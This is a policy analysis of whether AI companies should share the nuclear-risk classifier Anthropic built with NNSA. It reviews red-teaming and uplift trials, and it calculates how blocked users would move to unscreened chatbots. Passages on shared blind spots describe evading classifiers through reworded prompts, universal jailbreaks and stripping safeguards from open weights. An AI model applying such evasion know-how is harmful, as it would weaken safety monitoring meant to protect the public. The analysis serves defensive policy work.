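# Whether AI developers should share nuclear risk indicator lists and classifiers with one another

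## The nuclear classifier and what has been offered to other companies

In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, announced a classifier for spotting conversations about developing nuclear weapons. The classifier is a model that reads a conversation and labels it "concerning" or "benign". Anthropic built it from a list of warning signs from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the nuclear stockpile and for keeping nuclear weapons from spreading. Anthropic also offered its approach to other AI companies, which raised the question of whether developers should share such lists and classifiers.

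In a chatbot, a classifier runs alongside the main model and reads what the user and the model write, but does not write replies itself. Anthropic compares it to an email spam filter. Many classifiers produce a score, and the company chooses the score above which a conversation is flagged and what happens when it is. The measures Anthropic listed in July 2026 included blocking harmful content, steering the reply, restricting or closing the user's account, and investigating one actor across several accounts. A company can also let the conversation continue and keep the flag for later review.

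Nuclear subjects make this sorting hard. Power reactors and bombs rely on the same physical principles, so a classifier that reacted only to vocabulary would flag students, hospital physicists and arms-control researchers. Distinguishing them from someone working on a weapon requires some knowledge of how to make one, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. A list of indicators may therefore be an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information, because readers could learn from it what a weapons agency thinks is worth watching.

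### How Anthropic and NNSA built it

NNSA staff began red teaming Claude in April 2024, attacking the model to find its weaknesses and learn whether someone could use it to help make a weapon. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, which broke the news that November, the tests started with Claude 3 Sonnet, and a pilot programme running to February 2025 included the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed no frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) had entered before. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, but it told Axios, before the classifier existed, that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

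After a year of red teaming, NNSA and Anthropic moved from measuring the danger to building a defence. NNSA wrote a list of nuclear risk indicators, signs that separate possible weapons development from harmless discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff receive it. The list is not public, and Anthropic did not name the level. The level matters to anyone else who wants a copy, because an unclassified document is far easier to share than one that only a few cleared employees may read. The list's scope is also uncertain. Salem (2025), in *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool*, took the safeguard to cover dirty bombs, which scatter radioactive material with ordinary explosives, but Anthropic wrote only of nuclear weapons and proliferation.

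Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams then turned the list into a classifier. They did not explain how, but at least two designs fit their description. A company can give the list to a general language model as written instructions and ask it to judge each conversation against them, or it can train a separate model on many labelled examples. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, Anthropic used synthetic prompts to "train and test" the classifier, which suggests the second design. Anthropic itself said only that it used the prompts to check the classifier. If the classifier runs on written instructions, anyone who receives it also receives the list in plain words.

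NNSA had to keep certain information classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data and so could not send real conversations to the agency for labelling. They therefore tested the classifier on invented prompts. Anthropic used examples from NNSA to generate hundreds of test prompts, some concerning and some benign; FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the number as more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which compared the scores with the correct labels. Anthropic then revised the classifier based on NNSA's comments, and they repeated the process. In the test that Anthropic published, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the concerning prompts and none of the benign ones.

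NNSA therefore contributed its judgement to the list, the example prompts and the checking of results. A second company that received only the list would lack NNSA's judgement on the other two.

By the time of the announcement, the classifier was running on live conversations. Anthropic called it an experimental addition to its safeguards that monitored "a percentage of Claude traffic", but did not give the percentage. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* and Salem both described a tool that blocks conversations, whereas Anthropic described it as monitoring them. Flagged conversations then go through hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several of them together. This step cleared some chats about events in the Middle East that the classifier had wrongly flagged. A company that adopted the classifier without a similar step would need another way to identify such errors.

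### Five things to share

Talk of sharing "the classifier" runs together things that differ in who made them and in what a recipient could do with them.

The working method is the most modest thing to share. It covers how to arrange red teaming with an agency, obtain indicators in a form that company staff may read, and test on synthetic prompts. Anthropic has already published the outline. A fuller version might cover details the announcement left out, such as what form useful indicators take or how many rounds of checking the classifier needed. A company with only the method must still do the work with NNSA, which took about sixteen months from the first red teaming to the announcement. Nobody has said whether NNSA has the staff to repeat it for every developer that asks. In War on the Rocks' *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, the agency's administrator described modernising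 the stockpile and its supporting infrastructure as the job's foremost responsibility.

Having the nuclear risk indicator list would save a company much of that effort. The company could build a classifier for its own model and users, and revise the classifier when either changed. But NNSA wrote the list, so Anthropic may not be free to share it.

The test prompts are several hundred invented queries, each with its correct label. A company could test its own classifier on them and compare the results with another company's. It could also use the prompts as training examples. Because Anthropic generated them from NNSA's own examples, someone with a large enough set might be able to infer much of the indicator list.

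Anthropic could also run the classifier as a service for other companies, or let NNSA or an industry body run it. Another company would submit a conversation and receive a label, without seeing the indicator list or the classifier's inner workings. But it would have to send its users' conversations to whoever ran the service, and Anthropic had used synthetic prompts to avoid sharing user conversations.

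Weights are the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. A company that received the classifier's weights could run a full copy on its own machines, so its conversations would never leave them. But it could also query the copy without limits or monitoring, and the copy could be stolen. If Anthropic's classifier turns out to be a version of Claude with written instructions, there may be no separate weights to share, and any sharing would involve the instructions instead.

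### What Anthropic offered

Anthropic described its offer in a short announcement and a longer technical post. In both, it wrote that it would share "our approach" with the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body, in the hope that the partnership could be a "blueprint" for any AI developer that wanted to work with NNSA on similar safeguards. Anthropic added only in the longer post that it was "making these resources available" to other leading AI companies.

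Read strictly, the promise to share an approach covers the working method. The blueprint is the partnership itself, and a company that followed it would make its own arrangement with NNSA. The sentence about resources is broader and vaguer. "Resources" suggests objects, and Anthropic had already mentioned the indicator list, the test prompts and the classifier, but it doesn't specify which of them it means. It also says that it *will* share the approach but *is* making the resources available. In both places, though, the stated purpose is for others to "implement similar safeguards", which would be an odd way to describe giving them a finished safeguard.

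Reporters were divided on the same question. Semafor understood the offer as help for companies that wanted to build similar tools. FedScoop paraphrased a company spokesperson as saying that other companies could easily implement the tool, and "easily" better describes running a copy than working with a nuclear agency for more than a year. But a paraphrased remark is weak evidence of a commitment. In its published wording, Anthropic promised to share the method, without ruling out sharing more.

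The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), which Anthropic named as its channel, is a non-profit for companies that build the most capable AI systems. Its *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the board members listed in its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) come from the same six companies. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work, and intends to contribute. The six do not include xAI or any Chinese developer. "Any AI developer" is thus a much larger group than the FMF's membership, although Anthropic noted in July 2026 that the FMF plans to extend its information-sharing to outside parties.

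### What has followed

As far as the public record shows, nobody, including Anthropic, NNSA and the FMF, had reported a transfer of any of the five things by early October 2026, and no other company had announced that it used the classifier.

The FMF has a programme on the subject. Its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page gives the aim as developing shared understandings of threats, evaluations and safeguards, but the only news item on the page is the Axios story about Anthropic's announcement. In January 2026 the programme published a research update, *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, which lists keyword-flagging classifiers among several possible safeguards but does not mention the one that Anthropic built with NNSA. The update came out of workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The participants set aside weapons development, the subject of Anthropic's list and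 classifier, because progress on it would have required highly classified information. They concentrated on the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of civilian facilities.

News of a transfer is also missing from other places where it might appear. Between December 2023 and February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum announced research grants, new members and an information-sharing agreement, but no nuclear safeguard. In July 2026, Anthropic described its part in the Forum without mentioning NNSA or a shared classifier.

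A lack of public information about sharing is weak evidence that none has taken place. The Frontier Model Forum warns that publications on AI and nuclear threats may create "information and attention hazards". An attention hazard is the risk that publicity leads malicious people to an idea they would otherwise have overlooked. The Forum releases material from the programme only after experts have reviewed it. A private briefing for the other five members would leave no public trace, and a company might use a shared classifier without saying so. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic kept its promise. They also cannot assume that the conditions of August 2025 still hold, because the Pentagon moved in late February 2026 to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, as Padmanabhan (2026) reported in *OpenAI strikes deal with US Department of War*.

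Anthropic, NNSA and the other developers still have to decide whether to share at all, and which of the five things to share. The benefit depends on how much AI models add to nuclear risk, and on how much more misuse several companies could stop with a common safeguard than one company could alone. US law on nuclear secrets may forbid some transfers even if they would be useful, and people might learn from a list or classifier that was meant to catch them. People working in biology and chemistry have faced the same conflict, because sharing a safeguard can also spread the information it contains. Competition between the companies could hinder even a lawful and safe exchange, and a classifier that works on Claude's traffic may work badly on another chatbot's. The terms of any sharing depend on all of these questions, so they come last.

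## Judging how much nuclear risk AI models add

Sharing indicator lists and classifiers does little good if AI models give people no real help towards a nuclear weapon. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the help a model gives beyond what a person could get from other sources, such as a search engine or a library. A chatbot that explains fission correctly provides no uplift if a textbook explains it just as well. Researchers therefore have to measure uplift by comparing people who have the model with similar people who have only those other sources.

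### What stops someone from getting a bomb

Building a nuclear weapon requires fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction), facilities, skilled people and knowledge. A terrorist group could hardly build the industrial plant needed to produce fissile material, so it would have to steal or buy the material. A state can build the plant, but other governments and international inspectors may notice.

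Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that these two difficulties, getting the material and hiding the plant, have kept the odds of an undetected programme low for much of the period since the Cold War. Enriching uranium and extracting plutonium from spent fuel either produce detectable emissions or need large, visible facilities. The weapon can be assembled in small, scattered laboratories, so inspectors concentrate on the material. But they largely missed Iraq's secret programme, which came to light in 1991.

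A chatbot could lower the knowledge obstacle more directly than the other three. Some of this knowledge is in published papers and manuals, some is secret, and some is tacit skill that engineers acquire by doing the work and find hard to write down. The same chatbot answer could help one group and be useless to another. A small group of amateurs would lack nearly all of this knowledge, while a state with a civilian nuclear programme already employs people who have a good deal of it and might gain more from advice on making parts without attracting attention.

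### The Frontier Model Forum's workshops

The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) gives the AI industry's own account of these obstacles, drawing on workshops the Forum held with the Vienna Center in 2025. The nuclear security experts who took part named two outcomes as the most severe: theft of nuclear material in a form and quantity that might be usable in a weapon, and sabotage of critical systems at a nuclear site that causes a massive release of radiation.

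The Forum concluded that obtaining high-quality nuclear material is the hardest step for an attacker, and that dangerous knowledge matters less. Operators keep the material behind several independent physical and digital barriers, and give the most dangerous stocks the strictest protection. For this reason, the Forum considered nuclear sites and materials better protected against AI-related risks than biology or computer security, which lack such barriers.

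A thief still needs knowledge, but more about guards, buildings and transport schedules than about weapon physics. Operators protect their sites partly by limiting what outsiders can learn about them. Yet the civilian nuclear industry has long been open about its operations, which was less risky when people had to request documents and piece them together by hand. The experts thought a model might do that work quickly and find weaknesses in a site's protection. They thought it might also help attackers refine their plans, or write convincing false messages to deceive staff and exploit insiders. The Forum therefore described AI as a possible "accelerant" of existing threats and thought it less likely to create new ones.

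The experts reached these views through discussion, without experiments. The Forum called its analysis preliminary and wrote only that AI could "theoretically" weaken the existing protections.

The workshop participants also set aside weapons development, which is what NNSA wrote its indicators to detect. Their finding about material therefore doesn't show how much a model might help a group that had already obtained some, or a state that could produce its own. It's unclear whether NNSA's indicators would catch the conversations that worried the participants, because someone planning a theft could ask about shift patterns, fences and lorry routes without mentioning how a weapon works.

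The Forum acknowledged that it is hard to identify specialist knowledge in nuclear security that is harmful by itself, because much of the danger comes from getting past the same kinds of defences that protect other critical infrastructure. It suggested that testing and strengthening security at nuclear sites might be a better focus than AI capabilities. It also suggested using classifiers, with a link to Anthropic's technical post, removing some information from models, and restricting what the industry makes public. But it was unsure which further measures were needed, and whether AI companies or the nuclear industry should take them.

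### What developers have tested

NNSA's tests of Claude come closest to measuring help with weapons development, because the agency knows what a weapon-maker needs and which facts remain secret. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* explains that the risk is hard for a private firm to evaluate alone because weapons information is sensitive. Wendin Smith, an associate administrator at NNSA, told Axios in 2024 that there was a "national security imperative" to test whether AI could produce outputs that posed nuclear or radiological risks.

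Neither Anthropic nor NNSA has published the tasks, the scores or any comparison with people who used other sources. They built a classifier after a year of testing, which suggests that they took the risk seriously. But they could have built it as a precaution after finding nothing alarming, since Anthropic presented the work as a way to monitor the risk as its models improve.

Anthropic's system cards give much more detail on biological risks than on nuclear risks. The 2025 *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had a section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but its threat models and tests focused on biological ones. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave Anthropic's conclusion on all four kinds of weapon under a single heading. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the risk evaluations in the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview,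 the detailed results concern chemical and biological threats and the model's autonomy.

Amazon has published more about a nuclear test. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights in which 527 non-experts wrote attack plans in one of the four CBRN domains. Such trials have rarely dealt with nuclear weapons. The paper lists ten earlier studies with human participants, nine of them wholly or mainly about biology. The other, which Anthropic ran in 2024 with 30 experts, mixed the domains and found no significant uplift from Claude 3.

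In the nuclear part of Amazon's trial, 135 people played a black-market smuggler with an apocalyptic ideology and $75,000 to spend. None had completed more than two courses in nuclear science. They had to plan how to acquire enough fissile material for one weapon and carry it across an international border. They did not have to design or build the weapon, because Gupta and colleagues, like the Forum, considered illicit acquisition of material the primary risk.

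One group planned with an unreleased model, which Gupta and colleagues do not name, and another with only a search engine. A third group planned with the search engine on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Experts scored the plans without knowing which involved the model. Gupta and colleagues set a demanding standard for material uplift. The model had to raise scores by at least a tenth of the scale on some measure, and the gain had to be statistically significant for both new and revised plans.

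The nuclear results did not meet that standard. The experts rated the model's instruction as expert level in 26% of the nuclear plans that involved it, but those plans were not clearly better than the ones people wrote with a search engine. Technical experts put the average chance of delivering the material at 8%, and specialists in terrorism and organised crime at 14%. Both are below the study's threshold of 17%, which Gupta and colleagues derived from 23 known thefts or illicit transfers. Authorities recovered the material in 19 of those cases, leaving four possible successes. The records include only discovered cases, so the real success rate is uncertain.

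The trial could have missed a modest effect because each group had about 45 people and the definition of uplift was so strict. Participants had six hours to write a first plan and four to revise it, and nobody carried a plan out. The larger limitation is that the exercise ended once the material had crossed the border, so it tested something close to the theft that the Forum's workshops discussed, but not the weapons development that NNSA's list covers.

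The trial did find material uplift for radiological weapons, such as dirty bombs. Amazon responded by adding training data and updating its content filter, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. It is unclear whether NNSA's list covers radiological weapons. If it does not, a company that adopted the list would have no indicators for the one domain in which this trial confirmed uplift.

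A second Amazon document, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), reaches the same conclusion in less detail. It reports an uplift study by Nemesys, with nearly 800 participants, that placed the model below Amazon's risk threshold for nuclear weapons but found uplift in the radiological domain. The document includes no nuclear scores, and all the automated CBRN tests it reports concern biology or chemistry.

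The two Amazon papers may describe the same study, although the numbers of participants differ. If they do, Amazon cleared Nova 2.0 Lite for nuclear risk based on a smuggling exercise. But the company's threshold is whether a model would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, a much broader question.

### Whether models have anything to give away

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, has a background in nuclear safety and doubts that the classifier is useful. In the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, she calls Anthropic's promise "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier serves no purpose if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

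Khlaaf had made a broader case in *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024), the year before the classifier appeared. The paper called the CBRN risks of general AI models hypothetical and argued that attention to them had crowded out debate about present military uses such as surveillance and targeting. It also argued that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data. If so, a model could not work out a secret design from public physics.

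*Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) gives a further reason for doubt: nuclear work demands precision. It discusses AI-written licensing documents for nuclear plants, where a tiny mistake can be catastrophic and is easy to overlook in fluent text. It cites an OpenAI study in which GPT-4o and a Claude model scored below 50% on simple factual questions, whereas engineers expect nuclear systems to be 95 to 99% reliable. The same reasoning applies to weapons, since a person without training could not tell a correct instruction from a plausible wrong one and might have no safe way to test either.

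This objection is stronger for amateurs than for states, whose trained engineers can check a model's calculations, throw out the bad ones and still save time. The scores that Guerra and Khlaaf cite also come from models several generations behind those available in late 2026.

The argument about training data depends on what knowledge a weapon-maker lacks. A model that has never seen a secret cannot repeat it. But much of the difficulty may lie in finding, connecting and understanding published material, and a model can help with that without having seen any secrets. Allison and Herzog make this case, arguing that models trained on open scientific literature and technical manuals may guide less experienced people through work that once needed specialists, and may even replace some tacit knowledge. This could happen without companies intending it, because they have commercial reasons to make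 general models better at mathematics, coding and science, and those abilities carry over to weapons work.

Allison and Herzog also point to the speed of progress. In 2023, models performed about as well as undergraduates on certain standardised tests. By 2025 they had some specialised scientific and engineering skills, although these were often narrow and less reliable than a human researcher's. Models have also continued to improve at computer security, which matters for the sabotage of nuclear sites. In September 2026 Anthropic described the cyber capabilities of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the strongest of any model it had released. Those capabilities still fall some way short of what sabotaging a reactor would require, since operators can cut critical control systems off from outside networks.

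To explore what fast progress could mean for states, Allison and Herzog built a simple mathematical model. Their Relative Advantage Index is

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

where P(t) is the ability of would-be nuclear states to evade detection at time t, and D(t) is the ability of the rest of the world to detect them. They set P at 20 and D at 50 to begin with, so the index starts at −30 and detection has the advantage. P then grows along an S-shaped curve, quickly at first and more slowly later, as commercial technology improves. D rises in occasional steps, because governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis. If P overtakes D, a state has a better chance of hiding a weapons programme.

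The index's starting values are assumptions, and Allison and Herzog offer it as an aid to thinking rather than a forecast. It can illustrate what would follow if AI made concealment easier, but it is not evidence that AI has done so.

Allison and Herzog discuss a contrary argument by Montgomery that states may struggle to absorb new technology into their nuclear programmes, as they did in the past when equipment was complex and institutions were weak. They answer that general-purpose AI is so common that states probably already have people skilled in using it, and compare these people to the Ukrainian drone racers who became the core of the country's military drone operations. The comparison is limited because skill with a chatbot doesn't supply fissile material, whereas drone racers already had machines much like the military ones.

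Guerra and Khlaaf do see a danger if companies train models on sensitive nuclear data. Models retain traces of their training data, and attackers can extract some of it. They expect both AI-assisted licensing and OpenAI's work with US national laboratories on nuclear weapons security to require such data. This is consistent with Khlaaf's objection to the classifier, because that objection assumes Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Outsiders cannot check this assumption for any commercial model, and it could be true for one company but not another. A classifier that was superfluous on Claude might then be useful elsewhere.

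NNSA is in the best position to judge whether the missing knowledge is secret, scattered or tacit. If the agency briefly stated whether Claude gave its testers anything that public sources did not, other developers would learn more about weapons development than they can from Amazon's trial. But if the answer were yes, people who want to build a nuclear weapon would also learn that the model might help them.

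A classifier could have some use even if AI models added no nuclear risk. People may ask a chatbot for help with a weapon whether or not it can provide any, and the classifier scans their messages as well as the replies. A company could therefore notice and investigate someone who appeared to be working on a weapon.

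## Judging what common adoption would add to one company's safeguard

Anthropic's classifier protects only Claude, so someone whose conversation it blocks can put the same question to another company's chatbot within minutes. This displacement of blocked users to models with weaker safeguards is the main argument for sharing. If most blocked users move, the risk depends less on the quality of Anthropic's classifier than on the safeguards of the least protected model capable of helping them. This argument holds only if some models can give such help, and the evidence so far hasn't settled whether they can.

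### The weakest-link argument

Economists have studied this kind of problem as a question about public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to pay for them. The usual assumption was that a community gets the sum of what its members contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. If xᵢ is what member i contributes and X is what everyone gets, the three rules are:

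- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = the smallest xᵢ
- Best shot: X = the largest xᵢ

Neighbours who each maintain a stretch of flood wall face the weakest-link rule, because the water comes in at the lowest stretch. Laboratories looking for a vaccine are closer to the best-shot rule, because one good vaccine can serve everyone.

Suppose that people make 100 attempts to get help with a nuclear weapon, spread evenly over five equally useful chatbots. A chatbot with the classifier catches 94.8% of the attempts made on it, the rate from Anthropic's test on synthetic prompts, and stops every attempt it catches. Of the people it stops, 80% switch to an unscreened chatbot if one exists, and the rest give up. All of these numbers except the 94.8% are invented for illustration.

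If only one of the five services has the classifier, it catches about 19 of the 20 attempts it receives. About 15 of those people go to another service, so only 4 of the 100 attempts are stopped. If four services have it, they catch about 76 attempts, but 61 of those people move to the fifth service, so about 15 attempts are stopped. If all five have it, people who are blocked can't switch to a service without it, and about 95 attempts are stopped.

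| Services with the classifier | Attempts caught | Finally stopped if 80% switch | Finally stopped if 40% switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 38 | 8 | 23 |
| 3 | 57 | 11 | 34 |
| 4 | 76 | 15 | 46 |
| 5 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

The first company to adopt the classifier stops about 4 attempts, and the last adds about 80 to the total. The difference is smaller if fewer people switch services, as the right-hand column shows. It could also be larger, because careful people might choose an unscreened service from the start, and early adopters would then see few of the people they most wanted to catch.

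Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule fits this example only roughly. Under the strict rule, four screened services and one unscreened service would give no protection. Here they give some, because some people give up when a service blocks them. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) covers such "weaker-link" goods and treats Hirshleifer's rule as the extreme case.

Catching people follows the sum rule instead, because each service that adopts the classifier catches another 19 attempts, wherever those people go next. A company that investigates them or alerts the authorities benefits even if its rivals do nothing. The case for common adoption is therefore stronger if the aim is to deny people help than if it is to find out who is asking.

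Writing the indicator list is closer to the best-shot rule, since NNSA could in principle write one good list for everybody. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested how the rules affect free riding (enjoying a good while leaving others to provide it). As theory predicted, free riding was least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule. If companies behave similarly, they will tend to leave developing a list to someone else, but will be readier to run a finished classifier if they expect the others to run it too. However, the experiments were simplified games, and AI companies have legal and commercial worries that the players did not.

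### What other developers do about nuclear misuse

The example assumes that the other services start with no nuclear classifiers. If they already had equally good ones, Anthropic's would add very little. Companies seldom describe individual classifiers, but most large developers publish a frontier safety framework, which sets out the catastrophic risks the company tests for and how it will respond to them.

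OpenAI has made nuclear weapons a lower priority. Its first Preparedness Framework tracked nuclear threats together with chemical, biological and radiological ones (CBRN). In April 2025 OpenAI made nuclear and radiological risks a "research category", for dangers that could be severe but did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. A year later it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. This document's CBRN category includes nuclear weapons, but OpenAI writes that it builds its safeguards principally against biological and chemical threats. The descriptions of the upper two of its three CBRN capability tiers do not mention nuclear weapons.

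OpenAI defends this choice partly by arguing that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get, and that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The second reason is a good argument for offering OpenAI the indicator list, because NNSA wrote the list so that a private company's staff could use it. OpenAI says it will keep working on nuclear threat models and consult national security bodies. Its position may change soon. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the older framework.

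Google gives nuclear weapons the same formal standing as chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a threshold for models that help people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The April 2026 version added a lower threshold for significant but less than severe harm. Both thresholds cover all four kinds of weapon, but the framework does not describe the scenarios Google uses to apply them. Amazon's threshold also covers all four, and Krishna and colleagues reported that the company had increased its monitoring after the radiological finding.

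Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity, and loss of control, but not nuclear weapons. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, which assesses one of the company's recent models, covers the same three areas. Meta does acknowledge in the framework that only government officials have the knowledge needed to assess certain catastrophic risks.

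Anthropic's framework is less explicit about nuclear weapons than one might expect from its classifier. Its changelog lists a CBRN threshold, added in March 2025, for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. A May 2026 revision concerned chemical and biological weapons, and the entry for the July 2026 version does not mention nuclear weapons.

The evidence is thinner for several other developers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research organisation METR, lists Microsoft and xAI among twelve companies with published frameworks, but a company with a framework does not necessarily screen for nuclear misuse. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, France's Mistral and the Chinese developers Zhipu, Minimax and 01.AI had signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments but had not published a framework by December 2025.

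These documents are an imperfect guide to what companies do. A company may train its models to refuse requests about nuclear weapons even if its framework omits them, while one that includes them may have promised very little. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks had "weak teeth", sometimes lacking numerical thresholds or independent audits. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them and calculated that a company that adopted all of its peers' leading practices would score 54%, three times the median. This suggests companies could learn a lot from one another, although the score measures what they have written down, not how much misuse they stop.

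If all six members of the Frontier Model Forum adopted the classifier, OpenAI and Meta would probably improve the most. But xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers would remain outside the group. If their models were as useful to a weapon-maker as the members' models, the result would be closer to the row for four services than to the row for five.

An unscreened model can also lead other developers to weaken their safeguards. When Google DeepMind decides whether a release is acceptable, it considers whether other public models are similarly capable and have weaker protections, because its own release would then add little risk. OpenAI may similarly adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, AiNews reported. This is reasonable for one company deciding alone, but if all companies reason this way, each can cite the others as grounds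 for doing less. Common adoption would remove that excuse. Google DeepMind writes that some mitigations lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

### Shared blind spots

If five companies run the same classifier, they also share its mistakes. In the worked example, nobody whom one screened service had stopped went on to try another. Suppose now that a determined person puts the same question to all five, and that each service has a classifier that catches 94.8% of such questions. If the classifiers miss independently of one another, the chance that at least one of them misses is

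1 − 0.948⁵ ≈ 0.23

or 23%. If the classifiers are identical, they all miss the same questions, and the chance stays at 5.2%. Uniformity is therefore better at stopping a single question. The person needs only one gap, and five different classifiers have more gaps between them.

But people can reword their questions. An attacker who finds a wording that gets past the shared classifier can use it on all five services. The most serious case is what Anthropic calls a universal jailbreak, a systematic way around the safeguards that lets someone extract long chains of weapons-related information. If each service had its own classifier, the same jailbreak would probably not defeat all five.

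This objection is weaker than it first appears. Even if five companies use different classifiers, an attacker who knows which one has failed can go to that service, and one may be enough. A shared flaw does make the danger last longer, because if one company closes the attacker's account or suspends its service, the attacker can still use the other four until they have all installed a repair.

Using different classifiers has a clearer advantage in detection. If a person tries five services whose classifiers miss independently, the chance that all five miss the attempt is below one in a million, compared with 5.2% if the classifiers are identical. Different classifiers are therefore more likely to let the person through somewhere, but also more likely to give at least one company a reason to investigate.

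A company could get some of both advantages by running the shared classifier together with one of its own. Someone would then have to get past both on the same service. If each company's own classifier also caught 94.8% and all the classifiers missed independently of one another, a person who tried all five services would succeed about 1.2% of the time (0.052 × 0.234), compared with 5.2% for the shared classifier alone. There would be more false alarms, since a benign conversation could trigger either classifier. Anthropic already combines different safeguards. Its October 2024 plans included real-time classifiers, access controls, slower monitoring and a search for jailbreaks after the event.

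In practice, different companies' classifiers would be partly independent. If two companies each trained a classifier on NNSA's list, the classifiers would make some different mistakes, but both would miss a warning sign that NNSA had left out. The classifiers would have even less in common if the companies shared only the working method and each developed its indicators separately with the agency, although the same experts might leave out the same sign both times.

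Sharing can also speed up repairs. When Anthropic discovers a jailbreak, it can generate similar synthetic examples and train a new classifier on them. One company's discovery could then protect all five, but only if they keep exchanging updates after the first transfer, because a company that never updated its copy would keep the flaws the others had repaired.

### Models that anyone can download

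Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what even adoption by every chatbot company could achieve. The classifier is separate from the model, so a person running a downloaded model can leave the classifier out. Training the model to refuse is not a dependable substitute because, as Google DeepMind notes, people who have the weights may be able to remove the safeguards. Theft of a closed model's weights would create the same problem. By May 2025, Anthropic had more than 100 security controls to protect its models' weights.

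In the worked example, an equally useful open-weight model would be a sixth service that nobody could screen. Even if the other five services all used the classifier, 80% of the people it stopped would turn to the open model, so the number of attempts ultimately stopped would fall from about 95 to about 19.

Defenders of safeguards can answer that this objection holds only if the open model is equally useful, and that the classifier still matters while the strongest models are closed. If the open model gave noticeably worse help and only 40% of the blocked users continued with it, about 57 attempts would be stopped. Some people would also lack the hardware or skill to run a large model, although many companies host open-weight models and sell access to them. These hosts could run the classifier on their own servers, so common adoption could usefully include them as well as developers.

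A classifier on closed models withholds a given level of help only until open models can provide it. If open models took a year to match today's closed models, the classifier would delay access to today's level of help by a year, and would still restrict any further help that newer closed models could give. General benchmarks are a poor measure of this delay, because a model could trail in programming or mathematics and still be just as good at finding and explaining old nuclear literature. The relevant comparison is between closed and open models on NNSA's tests, which are unpublished, so outsiders cannot say how long the delay would be.

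The length of the delay matters most for amateurs and small groups, who depend on services they can easily reach. A government weapons programme could buy the hardware and hire the engineers to run an open-weight model privately. It would have good reason to accept somewhat worse answers to avoid describing its work to a foreign company.

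## Checking what the law allows to be passed on

The case for common adoption depends on Anthropic being free to share what NNSA gave it. A company can normally publish its own safety work or give it away, but US law restricts some information about nuclear weapons, even some that is unclassified, no matter who holds it. The restrictions on the nuclear risk indicator list depend on its legal category, which Anthropic did not name. The list could be classified, unclassified but legally controlled, or an ordinary unclassified document.

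### Information that is secret from its creation

The strictest category is Restricted Data, whose legal basis is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines it as all information concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes anything the government has declassified or moved to another category.

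Under the "born secret" doctrine, Restricted Data is secret as soon as anyone produces it, whereas most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. *AI "Born Secret"?*, by Zhang and Henderson, gives the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 from public information. The government classified his work. In a court brief quoted by the New York Law Journal, it argued that Congress wanted such information kept confidential until officials had a chance to assess its importance.

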